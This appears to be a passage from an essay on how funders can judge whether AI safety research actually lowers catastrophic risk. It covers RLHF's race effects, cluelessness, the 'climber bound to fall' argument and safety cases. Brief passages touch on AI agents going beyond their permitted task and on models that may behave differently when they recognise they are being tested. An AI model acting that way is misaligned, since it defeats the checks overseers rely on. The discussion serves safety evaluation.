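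An evaluator who counted adoption would have called RLHF a great success. Christiano defended the work in his 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and the comments on it included two common replies to criticism like Nielsen's. One was that the team behind ChatGPT would have built RLHF, or something equally good, without the earlier safety research. That would limit both the harm and the benefit of the research. The other was a guess that if ChatGPT raised total investment in AI by 2 to 5 per cent, it brought forward AI with human-level general abilities by only one or two weeks.

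Whether two weeks matter depends on how people would have used them. Suppose a method cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points but brings dangerous systems forward by two weeks. If each lost week of preparation adds 0.02 points, then

net effect = −0.1 + 2 × 0.02 = −0.06 points

If each lost week adds 0.08 points instead, the method raises the risk by 0.06 points. Tests of the model's behaviour would give the same results in both cases.

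Nielsen also doubts that control is the main problem, because even a perfectly obedient AI system would give its owners great power, and armies or criminals could build versions without the safeguards. He suggests asking whether a piece of work makes AI companies more powerful or builds up governance and defences elsewhere in society. The question is useful, but judging work by it seems too strict, since a safeguard on a company's most dangerous model would be marked down simply because the company benefits.

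Publicity can also speed up the race to build more capable AI. When officials learn from a published test result how capable a model has become, investors also learn what their money could buy, and rival companies learn what is possible. An evaluator who considered only how officials respond would miss the effect on investors and rivals.

Training programmes may supply people whose work increases the risk. MATS found only three alumni working on AI capabilities in one survey, but Nielsen's argument also applies to alumni in safety jobs that make a company's products more attractive. A graduate who takes a capabilities job adds little to the danger if the company could easily have hired someone equally good, though the safety field still loses a researcher.

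Safety training can make a model's behaviour worse. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant details of a request change, can reinforce its existing bad tendencies. When they worked on all ten behaviours together, they rejected any method that improved some behaviours but seriously worsened another.

A funder can ask about these routes before paying for the work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) contains a questionnaire that asks researchers how their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. It also asks them to name a way the work could bring existential risks forward, and an applicant who can't name one has probably not looked very hard.

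### The climber who is bound to fall

Safeguards might also raise the risk by postponing failure. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk for her hands would help her climb higher, so she would fall further. Similarly, if AI systems are bound to fail eventually, and more powerful ones fail more destructively, a safeguard that delays the first disaster makes it worse. Until then, an evaluator would see fewer accidents and report success.

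Cappelen and colleagues discuss three ways to resist this argument. Optimists say that safety can improve faster than danger grows, so a disaster is not certain. Mitigators say that other measures can limit the damage from a disaster. Holists want to count the effects of all disasters and benefits, not only those of the first disaster. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safeguards depend on fallible people, that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than harm, and that even a brief lapse could be ruinous once systems are powerful enough.

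An example in the same paper shows that the holists have a good point. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but 2,000 fewer people die in total. Letting the village be destroyed would make sense only if this made the later attacks much less likely, for instance by prompting the town to protect itself.

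The argument against AI safeguards therefore depends on people learning from early disasters how to prevent later ones. Sometimes they do, but the operators at Three Mile Island were never told the lesson of the earlier incident at Davis-Besse. Developers can also learn without a disaster if they investigate the failures that safeguards catch. The argument is weakest against measures that limit damage. Cappelen and colleagues themselves accept that, in their analogy, fixing handles to the cliff could be a great idea, because someone who fell could grab one.

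### Hidden failure and cluelessness

Some people who advise AI safety projects warn of "hidden failure". A project reduces risk only if people adopt its work and the work is effective. Its staff can see adoption through users, citations and grants, but they may be unable to tell whether the work is effective. A company with a useless product eventually loses its customers, but a charity that tries to prevent a catastrophe may keep its funding and good reputation while achieving nothing or making the catastrophe more likely.

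The warning is fair, but experienced researchers can often say why a particular project is unlikely to help, for example because it addresses a harm that could not lead to a catastrophe. Their judgements can be wrong, but relying on them is better than treating the number of users as proof that a project helps.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving, said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that the odds of large-scale AI safety work doing more good than harm may be worse than 51 to 49. He still thinks the work is worth doing. To see why, suppose that a project will change the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, with a 51 per cent chance that it lowers the risk and a 49 per cent chance that it raises it. Then

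expected change = 0.51 × (−0.1) + 0.49 × 0.1 = −0.002 points

With 8 billion people alive, the project saves 160,000 lives on average. But if the true odds were 49 to 51, it would cause 160,000 deaths on average, and nobody can estimate such odds to within two percentage points.

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, meaning that people don't even know whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad overall. James Lenman used it in 2000 to criticise the view that an act's rightness depends on its consequences. In his example, a bandit who spares a villager may allow a tyrant to be born many centuries later. Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that such possibilities need not affect the decision, because sparing the villager could just as easily prevent a tyrant's birth. She thought the problem was more serious when there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects and no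 clear way to weigh them. RLHF fits that description because it made models better behaved but also helped to start a race.

One response is to make a best estimate and act on it. That is reasonable if the estimate has some basis, but when informed people could defend any figure from 45 to 55 per cent, choosing 51 hides that uncertainty. Another is to prefer projects with more modest aims, for which Karnofsky thinks odds of 60 to 40 are more plausible. This makes harm less likely but may leave the largest risks unaddressed.

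Doing nothing also has unknown long-run effects, so cluelessness is not a reason to withhold funding. It affects some projects more than others. A project that helps hospitals keep working during a cyberattack has few obvious ways to make an AI catastrophe more likely, while one that makes a company's model more useful has at least one. Funders can compare these risks without knowing the exact odds.

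### Choosing between two projects

Suppose a funder has two applicants, one who trains models to lie less and another who builds controls that cut off an AI agent's access to other computers when it goes beyond its permitted task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* supports considering both kinds of work, because limits on how people use a system can reduce risk without changing the model.

#### Markers as a basis for estimates

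If markers can support estimates of risk reduction, the funder can combine them with judgements about carry-over and side routes. The figures here are invented.

| | Honesty training | Agent controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in risk if it works on dangerous systems | 0.020 points | 0.006 points |
| Chance that it works on them | 25% | 70% |
| Risk added by side routes | 0.002 points | 0.001 points |
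| Expected cut in risk | 0.0030 points | 0.0032 points |

The controls have a slightly higher expected benefit. If the chance that honesty training carries over were 30 per cent instead of 25, its expected benefit would rise to 0.0040 points and exceed that of the controls. The tests that each team has run cannot establish a difference that small.

Estimates are more useful when the projects are similar. If two honesty methods are equally likely to carry over and have similar side effects, the one that reduces lying by 30 points is probably better than the one that reduces it by 15. We don't need to know the chance of carry-over to make this comparison, because it affects both methods in the same way.

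#### Markers as a way to find failing work

A more cautious funder might use markers only to decide what to drop. Suppose the funder gives honesty training a 20 per cent chance of working on dangerous systems. The funder also thinks the training has a 95 per cent chance of working on today's models if it would work on dangerous systems, and a 60 per cent chance if it would not. Success in today's tests then raises the funder's estimate from 20 to only 28 per cent, but failure cuts it to 3 per cent.

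This approach needs weaker assumptions than a full estimate of risk. It gives the funder good reason to stop paying for a method that current models defeat. But if both projects pass their tests, the funder cannot use it to choose between them.

#### Safety cases

The remaining option is to stop judging programmes by markers and ask whether particular systems are safe. A safety case is a report in which a developer argues step by step, citing evidence, that one system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the arguments hold. Its example objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

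Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s. Critics said that the existing design rules did not encourage companies to examine the safety of the whole system. In a safety case, the developer must explain why the evidence is sufficient, and reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the explanation convinces them. A safety case also states its scope, which limits how far anyone has to extrapolate. The illustration allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the model's tools, after which the developer must make a new case.

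However, a safety case for so rare an event has to rely mainly on argument. By the rule of three, confirming a risk as low as one in ten million a year from a clean record alone would take about 30 million years. Buhl and colleagues report that critics say safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. A developer who used tests of today's model to argue that a later one was safe would face the same doubts as the funder about carry-over and honesty.

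A safety case also assesses a system, not the programme that the funder has to judge. A model may be safe for reasons unrelated to a charity's work, and good work may reduce the risk from a model that remains unsafe. But the funder can use a draft safety case to find claims the developer cannot yet support, and then ask which project would help to support them.

If a developer can show that its model rarely lies in tests but can't show that it behaves the same way outside them, a better score on the same tests would add little. Controls that work even when the model is dishonest would add more, provided that the model can't disable them. This gives the funder a reason to choose the controls regardless of the narrow difference in the table, unless the honesty team can show that its results hold when models don't recognise that they are being tested.
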